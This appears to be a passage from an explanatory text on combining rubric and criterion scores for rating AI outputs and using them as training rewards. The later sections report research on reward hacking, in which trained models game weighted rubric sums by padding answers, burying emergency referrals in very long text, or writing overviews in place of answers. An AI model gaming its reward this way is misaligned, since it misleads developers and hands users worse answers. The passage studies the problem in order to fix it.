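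A developer can test for halo before choosing a remedy, for example by mixing a few fluent but wrong answers and a few clumsy but correct ones in with the ordinary outputs. If raters who know the subject give the fluent answers higher marks for accuracy, the accuracy scores are partly measuring fluency. Raters who don't know the subject may make the same mistake because they can't spot the errors, so the test works only with raters able to spot them.

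## Combining criterion scores into one verdict

When raters score an answer on several criteria, a developer who wants one verdict needs a rule for combining the scores. The sixth premise of the argument from cognitive load is that this rule produces the verdict the developer wanted. Combining the scores well cancels some of the raters' random errors, but a bad rule can rank answers wrongly even when every criterion score is right.

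### How much noise an average removes

Suppose a rater scores an answer on *k* criteria, and each score contains a random error with variance *t*². Errors on any two criteria correlate at *r*, which is above zero if, for example, halo pushes them in the same direction. By the same formula as for averaged ratings of conference talks, the average of the scores has an error variance of

*t*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

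With four criteria and uncorrelated errors, this comes to 0.25*t*², so averaging removes three-quarters of the error variance. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it comes to 0.625*t*², and averaging removes only three-eighths. Adding more criteria doesn't help much, because the error variance never falls below *rt*², which is half the original when *r* is 0.5.

Suppose the same rater could instead give one overall score with an error variance of *s*². Splitting gives a less noisy result when *t*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* is smaller than *s*². With four criteria, *t*² has to be below 4*s*² if the errors are uncorrelated, and below 1.6*s*² if they correlate at 0.5. Splitting can therefore reduce noise even when single criteria are harder to judge than the whole answer. People sometimes do agree less on a narrow criterion than on overall quality, as Nvidia's annotators did on coherence.

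If an overall score has an error variance of *s*² and each criterion score has 1.5*s*², the average of four criterion scores has an error variance of 0.375*s*² when their errors are unrelated, 0.94*s*² when the errors correlate at 0.5, and 1.05*s*² when they correlate at 0.6. The average is therefore much more precise than an overall score when errors are unrelated, but slightly less precise when they correlate at 0.6.

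The test is harder to pass when rating time is taken into account, because the developer might get overall scores from four raters in the time it takes to collect four criterion scores. If the raters' errors are unrelated, averaging their overall scores gives an error variance of 0.25*s*². To beat that, the criterion scores must each have an error variance below *s*² if their errors are unrelated, or below 0.4*s*² if their errors correlate at 0.5.

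These comparisons assume that the overall score and the average are meant to measure the same thing. They also cover only random error. A layperson who believes in antibiotics will overrate the accuracy of answer B every time, and averaging that score with three others reduces the effect of the mistake but doesn't correct it.

### Equal weights

The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Equal weights keep noise lowest when all the scores are equally noisy. Suppose each of four scores has error variance *t*² and the errors are unrelated. If one criterion carries 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the verdict's error variance is 0.52*t*², about twice the 0.25*t*² for equal weights, because the verdict depends mostly on one score.

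The best-known argument for equal weights is about accuracy, though. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with several formulas' predictions from the same information. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to some cases and tested them on others.

| What people had to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
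|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat the fitted weights in three of four comparisons. Fitted weights did better where there was plenty of data, with 11 test scores for each of 861 patients. The grade studies had only 90 students and 10 measures, and weights estimated from so few cases partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests that fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per measure to outperform equal ones.

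Even random weights did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same results.

The argument comes with conditions, and criterion scores for AI outputs don't always meet them.

Criterion scores need a common scale before they can be added. Dawes calls it nonsensical to weight raw scores equally when their units differ. Even criteria rated on the same five-point scale can differ in spread. In the HelpSteer2 data, correctness scores varied about twice as much as coherence scores, so a typical difference in correctness counts about twice as much in a plain sum. The standard remedy is to divide each score by its criterion's standard deviation, but this would also magnify the coherence scores, which annotators could hardly agree on.

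The designer must also know whether a higher or lower score on each criterion is better, and that direction must stay the same whatever the other scores are. Accuracy usually meets this condition, but verbosity doesn't, since some answers are too short and others too long.

Finally, the criteria should not be negatively correlated. Dawes points out that if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80. If *X* and *Y* have correlation *ρ*, the sums correlate at (4 + 5*ρ*)/(5 + 4*ρ*). The last column below converts the correlation between the sums into the share of pairs that they would rank in opposite orders, assuming normally distributed scores.

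| Correlation between the two criteria | Correlation between the two sums | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

The choice of weights hardly matters when the criteria tend to agree, but when they conflict strongly, two reasonable people who disagree about the weights could reach opposite verdicts on half of all pairs. The evidence from training suggested that conflicting criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, are most worth rating separately, so Dawes's reassurance about weights is weakest for the criteria that developers have most reason to separate.

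People who disagree about the weights can still settle on equal ones. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over a new police bullet, with each side arguing for or against particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet chosen this way was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. The result didn't depend much on the weights, because all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on every criterion, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

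### Matching the overall verdict

Developers can check a formula by testing whether the combined scores predict raters' overall verdicts. They rarely have an outcome, such as a later diagnosis, to check it against.

In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two Japanese recordings of a sentence with an English original. Three native Japanese speakers judged most pairs. Each first chose the better recording overall, then said which, if either, was better on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the share of listeners who preferred recording B from the share who preferred A. They then added the five differences with equal weights.

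This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 pairs. A more flexible model, which weighted each dimension separately and allowed for ties, was right in 92.1%. For Spanish recordings, the equal-weight sum was right in 82.6% of 293 pairs. The Spanish annotations were themselves less consistent. All three listeners agreed on the overall winner in about 48% of pairs, compared with 60% in Japanese.

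These figures are high for such a crude formula, but the order of the questions probably raised them, since listeners may have made their later answers match the choice they had just made. The sum also pools three people's answers to five questions, so it is weak evidence of how well one listener's criterion judgments would predict that listener's verdict. Huo and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that people reach an overall preference by adding up the dimensions.

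In a second example, *Beyond Unidimensionality* (Sharma and Basnet, 2026) predicted EA Sports' overall ratings of 9,669 footballers from experts' scores for 28 attributes, such as dribbling and sprint speed. EA Sports constructs each overall rating from these attributes, so the study can't show how well a weighted sum would match a separate overall judgment. A weighted sum explained 81.4% of the variation in ratings (an R² of 0.814) among players left out when fitting the weights. The study does show that a single general score can lose information, because the one factor that best summarised all 28 attributes explained only 26% to 30% of the variation in overall ratings.

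Changing the weights also seems to make little difference to rubric scores. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on each one the same, and varied only how they combined those judgments. They tried weights based on each criterion's importance, an alternative weighting scheme from earlier research, and versions of both that first grouped related criteria. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%. The simplest method was best with one judge and within 0.3 points of the best with the other.

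Both judges were AI models, but a flat maximum would produce the same pattern with human judges. However, all four methods were weighted averages. The experiment did not test a rule that fails an answer for one serious fault, so it provides no evidence that such a rule would make as little difference.

Comparing the sum of criterion scores with the rater's overall verdict cannot show by itself whether splitting the judgment helps. If the two match, splitting may have added little, since raters could have given the verdict directly. The criterion scores might still be useful because their sum is less noisy or because they show where an answer falls short, but a close match is not evidence of either. If the two differ, a standard independent of both is needed to tell which is wrong, because the rater may have combined the criteria badly or may have noticed something that none of them covered.

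Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the disease's overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did predict survival.

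The doctors evidently noticed something useful but lost it when they combined their observations. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers chose the formula's weights to predict survival, while the doctors were rating severity. Still, without the survival times, readers would probably have taken a mismatch between the formula and the doctors as evidence against the formula.

### When adding gives the wrong answer

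No weighted sum of criterion scores can reproduce every verdict. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, and two answers both give instructions. One set would work, while the other contains errors that make it useless. A developer forced to choose would prefer the inaccurate answer, but would prefer the accurate one if the question were about treating a cold.

No weighted sum can produce both preferences. The two poisoning answers have the same low safety score, and the two harmless answers have the same high one, so safety can't affect which answer in either pair gets the higher total. Only accuracy can, and greater accuracy moves the total in the same direction in both pairs. A heavy penalty for harm will rank every harmful answer below every safe one, but it will still rank the working poisoning instructions above the useless ones.

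Decision theorists call the missing condition preferential independence. A group of criteria meets it if, when outputs have the same scores on all the other criteria, a person's preferences among scores on the group don't depend on what those shared scores are. Criteria are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them meets the condition. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) states the standard result that, with three or more criteria, some sum can represent a person's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. It cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook, which first circulated in manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975).

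"Some sum" is weaker than it sounds, because it need not be a sum of the scores that raters would naturally give. Smith and Dyer's example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length (and by a term for consumption, held constant here). Consider three lives:

| | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Years | Quality × √years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and healthy | 1.0 | 2 | 1.41 |
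| In between | 0.6 | 18 | 2.55 |
| Long and poor | 0.2 | 50 | 1.41 |

This person clearly prefers the life in between. Suppose an analyst asks about quality and length separately and then adds the answers. The person would naturally place a quality of 0.6 halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, and 18 years halfway between 2 and 50, since √18 is the average of √2 and √50. Whatever weights the analyst chooses, the middle life's total is therefore the average of the other two totals, so it can never come first.

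Preferences here are mutually independent, so the scores can be combined correctly by adding their logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. But to build this sum, the analyst has to ask how much length the person would give up for each improvement in quality. Smith and Dyer calculate that asking these questions properly puts the halfway point for quality at about 0.45 instead of 0.6. They consider the questions very difficult to answer and note that analysts often skip them.

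Rating forms usually leave out trade-offs between criteria. A rater who gives accuracy a 3 probably means it is halfway between a 1 and a 5, without considering how much clarity would make up for the difference. If an answer needs both accuracy and clarity to be of any use, adding the two scores will overrate answers that have only one. Keith Yamamoto made a similar objection to NIH's proposed formula for grant applications.

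As long as more of each quality is always better, a sum can be roughly right overall even if it is wrong about particular cases. In the ellipse experiment that Dawes cites, the true values came from multiplying pairs of features and adding the products, so each feature's effect depended on the others. An equal-weight sum still correlated with those values at 0.97. The poisoning example is a more serious problem for sums because more accuracy is sometimes worse.

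A developer can sometimes fix such a case by changing the criteria. If each question has its own rubric, accurate instructions can earn points on questions where they help the user and lose points on questions where they would help the user hurt someone. The rubric's writer has then already accounted for the interaction between accuracy and harm, so the scores can simply be added.

### Minimum scores and strict priority

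A weighted sum always allows compensation, meaning that success on some criteria can make up for failure on another. Answer B, with its useless antibiotics, can win if completeness and clarity are weighted heavily enough. Two other kinds of rule restrict compensation.

One rule sets a minimum score on certain criteria, and any answer that scores below a minimum fails regardless of its other scores. Another rule ranks the criteria by priority. The answer with the higher score on the most important criterion wins, and each later criterion counts only when the answers tie on all the earlier ones. A third answer, C, helps show how the rules differ. It says only "See a doctor" and scores 5 for accuracy, 1 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 5 for safety.

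| Rule | A: paracetamol | B: antibiotics | C: "See a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | **17** | 14 | 16 |
| Sum with completeness and clarity tripled | 31 | **34** | 28 |
| At least 3 for accuracy and safety, then equal-weight sum | **17** | fails | 16 |
| Strict priority: safety, accuracy, clarity, completeness | second | third | **first** |

The minimum score keeps out B however much weight completeness gets, but a small scoring error near the cut-off can change the verdict. Suppose noise in the scores gives a good answer a 5% chance of failing each minimum. If the errors are unrelated, the answer clears four minimums 81% of the time and ten only 60% of the time. Averaging lets errors partly cancel, whereas each added minimum is another chance for an error to reject a good answer. This rule also doesn't rank failing answers against each other. That is an advantage with the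 poisoning instructions, because accurate ones get no credit for their accuracy.

Strict priority picks C because it ties with A on safety and accuracy and scores one point higher on clarity. C's nearly empty content doesn't affect the verdict. The problem gets worse with finer scales. If raters score safety from 1 to 100, ties become rare, and an answer with 91 beats an answer with 90 even if the gap is noise and the second answer is better in every other way. Such a verdict depends on one score with the full error variance *t*² from the error formula, rather than on an average.

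Strict priority is an extreme form of weighted sum. On four five-point scales, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 always produce the same ranking as strict priority, because a one-point lead on the first criterion adds 125 and the largest possible lead on the other three adds only 124. Like the weighted sum, strict priority would therefore rank the accurate poisoning instructions above the useless ones.

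Many developers will want a minimum score for safety and a sum of the scores for everything else. How the safety requirement is defined matters. Dai and colleagues limited the average harm score across a chatbot's answers, which allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are mild enough.

### When raters' majorities contradict each other

So far there has been one score per criterion. With several raters, the developer also has to combine people, and the order of the two steps can change the verdict. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe, and three raters judge it as follows:

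| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no |
| Rater 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

The majority is inconsistent even though each rater is consistent. Two of the three raters call the answer accurate and two call it safe, yet two reject it. Legal scholars discovered the problem in courts with several judges, for example in cases where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that it also arises outside courts. In one of its examples, a majority of workers accepts each of three claims: that a danger is serious, that a safety measure would work, and that its cost is bearable. Yet every worker votes against paying for the measure, because each rejects one of the claims.

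They also prove that no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective answers if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgments, gives all raters equal standing and treats all questions alike. This holds when the questions include two separate claims and their conjunction, as they do here. A developer therefore has to give up either the guarantee or at least one of those three conditions.

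| Rule | Verdict on this answer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each criterion, then apply the definition of "acceptable" | accept | Can overrule most raters, or even all of them, on the final verdict |
| Vote only on whether the answer is acceptable | reject | No collective view of which criterion it failed |
| Require a large majority on every question | none | Leaves many questions unsettled |
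| Let one rater decide | depends on the rater | Ignores the others |
| Have raters discuss until their views line up | depends on the discussion | May not work, and the ratings are no longer independent |

List and Pettit give a threshold for a large majority that guarantees consistent answers. With three linked questions, it is more than two-thirds, so three raters must all agree. Discussion can also make the majority's answers consistent if it leaves raters who can be ordered, for example from lenient to strict, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority's answers then match those of the middle rater, who is consistent.

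Split feedback normally uses the rule in the first row, because raters judge the criteria and a formula then applies the definition. If different people judge each criterion, nobody gives a verdict on the whole answer, so the developer never finds out that most raters would have rejected it.

Suppose three raters each judge whether an answer is accurate and whether it is safe, and an answer must be both to be accepted. If each rater judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, the majority is right about a given criterion 90% of the time. Voting on each criterion then accepts an accurate and safe answer about 80% of the time. Voting on the raters' overall verdicts accepts it only 70% of the time, because a rater who misjudges either criterion rejects it. When an answer is accurate but unsafe, voting on verdicts does slightly better, rejecting it 93% of the time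 instead of 91%. Which method is better depends on whether the developer more wants to avoid rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones.

### Three answers in a circle

Contradictions can also arise with one rater and no errors, if the rule is that the answer better on more criteria wins. This rule is tempting because it needs only comparisons, which people often make more consistently than scores. But take three answers that rank like this:

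| | Accuracy | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Answer Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Answer Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose answer X beats Y on accuracy and clarity, Y beats Z on accuracy and safety, and Z beats X on clarity and safety. Each answer loses to another on two of the three criteria, so none is best. If the ranking on each criterion were random, this would happen one time in 18. It should be rarer when the criteria mostly agree, and it can't happen when one answer ranks first on two of the three criteria.

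Preferences that form such circles don't fit on a scale, which needs preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew on experimental evidence to argue that in many economic situations no scale can represent people's actual preferences, even approximately. Overall judgments can therefore be circular too. A rater who chooses between answers by asking which is better in more ways will produce the same circle, even without scoring each criterion separately.

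A group of raters can also produce a circle. If one cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about safety, their majority votes on X, Y and Z match the table. This is an old problem in voting theory, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares its theorem about inconsistent majorities with established results on combining preferences.

Circles are especially hard for reward models, which give every answer a single score. If X's score is higher than Y's, and Y's is higher than Z's, then X's must be higher than Z's. A model trained on those three raters' choices fits them best by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for either answer in each comparison, although every comparison had a two-to-one winner.

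A weighted sum of scores avoids the circle because each answer gets a total that doesn't depend on its rivals. Strict priority also avoids it, and here puts X first if accuracy has the highest priority. Minimum scores avoid it by only sorting answers into those that pass and those that fail, without ranking answers within either group. Adding up comparisons, as in the speech study, can produce the circle. That study had only two recordings to choose between each time, but the same sum applied to X, Y and Z would favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

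To use a weighted sum reliably, the developer needs to know how far apart the answers are on each criterion, not just which is better. If X is far more accurate than the others and only slightly less safe, a weighted sum can rank it first even though Z beats it on two of the three criteria. That may well be the right verdict, but it depends on the weights and on whether raters' scores reflect how much the answers differ.

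## Combined criterion scores as a training reward

Some developers now use a rubric score as the reward instead of training a reward model on people's preferences. During training, an AI judge checks each new answer against the rubric. Rubric scores often produce better models than a single overall score from the same judge. But a model trained on a weighted sum of criterion scores can learn to score well on easy criteria while its answers get worse.

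### From rubric to reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric, usually guided by a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each one a reward. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

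The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

*R* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ)/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, so the feedback isn't split by criterion.

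Both methods beat the untrained model, and implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the criteria itself, did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle, with weights that are hard to tune.

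In a further experiment, they trained models on some HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The rubric rows all use implicit aggregation.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
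| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Part of the benefit arises because the judge can learn what a good answer contains from a rubric based on a reference answer. But rubrics helped even without that information. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them without a reference answer, the trained model scored 32.7%.

HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench test. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of a general improvement.

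### A checklist for each request

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared narrow and overall scores from the same AI judge. For each of 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots, a language model used answers of varying quality to write a checklist of ways an answer could fail. The judge scored answers from 0 to 100 on each item, and a program also checked items such as whether a required word appeared. A weighted average of the item scores determined which of two answers the model being trained should learn to prefer.

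| Feedback used in training | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the judge | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| The judge's scores for four general qualities, averaged | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Checklist for each request | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

InFoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two tests measure how often its answers beat another model's. Four general scores worked better than one overall score, and a specific checklist worked better still. On FollowBench, which also tests instruction following, checklist training raised the share of answers that met every requirement from 71.4% to 75.3%. But the reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

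One example suggests why the overall score was a poor guide. Of two answers to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both answers an overall score of 100, but with the checklist it gave them 95.2 and 0. The checklist method also used programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking narrow questions instead of an overall one.

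In early runs, models sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, a problem the specific criteria missed. Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding a general requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

### Better models and better ratings

In both studies, as in most research on rubric rewards, AI models applied the criteria and wrote most of them. Better training results therefore don't show that people would rate more consistently or accurately if they judged one criterion at a time. An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, and its judgment on one criterion can change when it sees the others, for reasons that may not apply to people.

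Even with an AI judge, ratings that train a better model aren't necessarily more accurate. On RewardBench, the checklist method picked the better answer on 71.4% of safety questions and 80.7% of hard chat questions, while Skywork did so on 93.0% and 89.9%. Yet the model trained with checklists did better on three of the study's five tests.

To learn whether rubrics improve human feedback, researchers would have to compare how people rate the same answers with and without a rubric. The training studies are more informative about combining criterion scores, because a formula can reward the wrong answer whether a person or a machine gave the scores.

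### Why training strains the formula

Suppose a rubric for the man with a cold gives five points for saying that antibiotics won't help. It gives one point each for six minor things: recommending rest, recommending fluids, recommending steam, listing warning signs, saying how long a cold lasts, and being friendly. One answer says only that antibiotics won't help. Another does all six minor things but recommends antibiotics.

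| Rule | Says only that antibiotics won't help | Meets the six minor criteria but recommends antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5/11 = 0.45 | **6/11 = 0.55** |
| No reward unless the essential criterion is met, then weighted sum | **5/11 = 0.45** | 0 |

The weighted sum is higher for the answer with the serious error, and the threshold reverses the order. A weight above six would also reverse it, but adding more minor criteria could undo this. The same problem can arise with the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Their instructions for writing medical rubrics call an answer "invalid" if it lacks an essential point, but with the weights they used in training, two important criteria outweigh one essential one.

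In an evaluation, this matters only if such answers turn up, but in training the model keeps changing its answers to earn more reward, so it may start producing them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, make the same point about scoring errors, which only add noise when the answers are fixed but give a model that is learning from the scores an incentive to exploit them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

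In a weighted sum, a point also counts the same however hard it is to earn. Suppose training could either raise the model's chance of meeting the essential criterion from 20% to 40%, or raise its chance of meeting each minor one from 50% to 90%. The first adds 5 × 0.2/11 = 0.09 to the average reward and the second adds 6 × 0.4/11 = 0.22. Learning to mention fluids is also easier than learning medicine. And if all 16 answers to a question miss the essential criterion, their scores can differ only on the minor ones, so training on that question can only teach the model to meet those.

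In the research on improper linear models, an equal-weight sum matched the true values of ellipses almost perfectly, but the ellipses did not change in response to their scores. The result is weaker evidence for using a simple sum as a training reward, because training changes a model's outputs to raise their scores.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether models exploit weighted sums in this way. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and had an AI judge score its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training.

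Training on a weighted sum of criterion scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

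They then trained the model again with different ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score with the whole rubric in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |
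| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the weights had no effect, which fits the earlier finding that different weighted averages give similar results. Grouping the criteria helped because the model earns a group's weight only when it meets every criterion in the group, which limits the reward for meeting an easy one. For example, if a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two 10% of the time, independently, then meeting the third earns the group's weight only 1% of the time.

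The last row is the study's proposed method, ProRubric. Each group of criteria covers one phase of care and ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's credit. ProRubric did no better on appropriateness than a single overall score given with the rubric in view.

The study attributes the loss to aggregation, but this explains only part of it. The best alternatives recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, and all of them left the model well below its starting level. The alternatives also had the judge give one verdict per group or per answer instead of one per criterion, so part of the gain could come from broader judgments rather than from a better rule for combining narrow ones.

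Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

### Failures that the rubric doesn't list

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it to the rubrics' content. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate AI judge. Three stronger AI judges then compared its answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

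On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A rubric can list the facts that an answer should include, but it can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

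This explanation and the one about aggregation could both be true. A threshold or group can stop a model from making up for a missed criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. That may be why better aggregation recovered only part of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But the evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational, and they didn't test whether adding criteria against errors and padding would fix the problem.

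Training can also reward answers that the judge has credited by mistake. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% of those it newly credited later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Such criteria need to be split further before a judge applies them.

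### Credit that depends on another criterion

A weighted sum of criterion scores rewards clear instructions for taking a medicine even if the medicine is useless. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. A weighted sum can also wrongly penalize an answer, for example for omitting a medical warning when it gave no medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to map which criteria depend on which, then reduces a criterion's score when its precondition is probably unmet. With one precondition, the adjusted score is

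*q* = *p*(*a* + (1 − *a*)*λ*),

where *p* is the judge's original score, *a* is the probability that the precondition holds, and *λ* is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Suppose the dosing instructions score 0.9, the chance that the medicine is suitable is 0.1, and *λ* is 0.2, the value for a strong dependency. The instructions then count for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25 instead of 0.9.

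Lv and colleagues trained two models both with GEAR and with a plain weighted sum, using the same criteria and judge. GEAR raised the average score on tests of health, writing and law from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. Where a precondition had failed, the average false credit or penalty fell from 9.2% of a rubric's total positive weight to 0.3%. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. Such human evidence on rubric rewards is rare, but this comparison measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts found them correct.

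A stricter rule, which removed all credit when the judge marked a precondition as failed, did worse than the plain sum. On the health test, the first model scored 54.6 with the strict rule, 56.7 with the sum and 62.9 with GEAR. This is probably because one mistaken verdict can remove credit that an answer deserved. In human-labelled cases, the strict rule kept only 23% of deserved credit, while GEAR kept 65%.

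Rewording the criteria produced about half of GEAR's gain. When the researchers wrote each precondition into the criterion that depended on it and kept the plain sum, the average score across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. As in the poisoning example, some problems with summing scores are easier to fix by rewording the rubric than by changing the formula.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

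Criteria with equal weights can still affect the reward unequally. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion based on how much more likely they are to say "yes" than "no". A criterion's gain is its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't.

Suppose a judge is never very sure whether an answer meets a vague criterion, so meeting one raises the score by only 5, while meeting a clear criterion raises it by 20. An answer that meets only the clear criterion then gains more than an answer that meets only two vague ones (20 versus 10), even though it meets fewer criteria and nobody chose to make the clear criterion more important.

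Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it to fix this, with the correct labels available. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores, just as standardising Nvidia's coherence scores would magnify their noise.

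Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each group of answers, the method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, then moves any score outside that range to the nearest limit. This put 77.2% of groups in the right order. The model scored 43.32 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, before training, 45.83 after training on the raw scores, and 52.24 after training on the limited scores.

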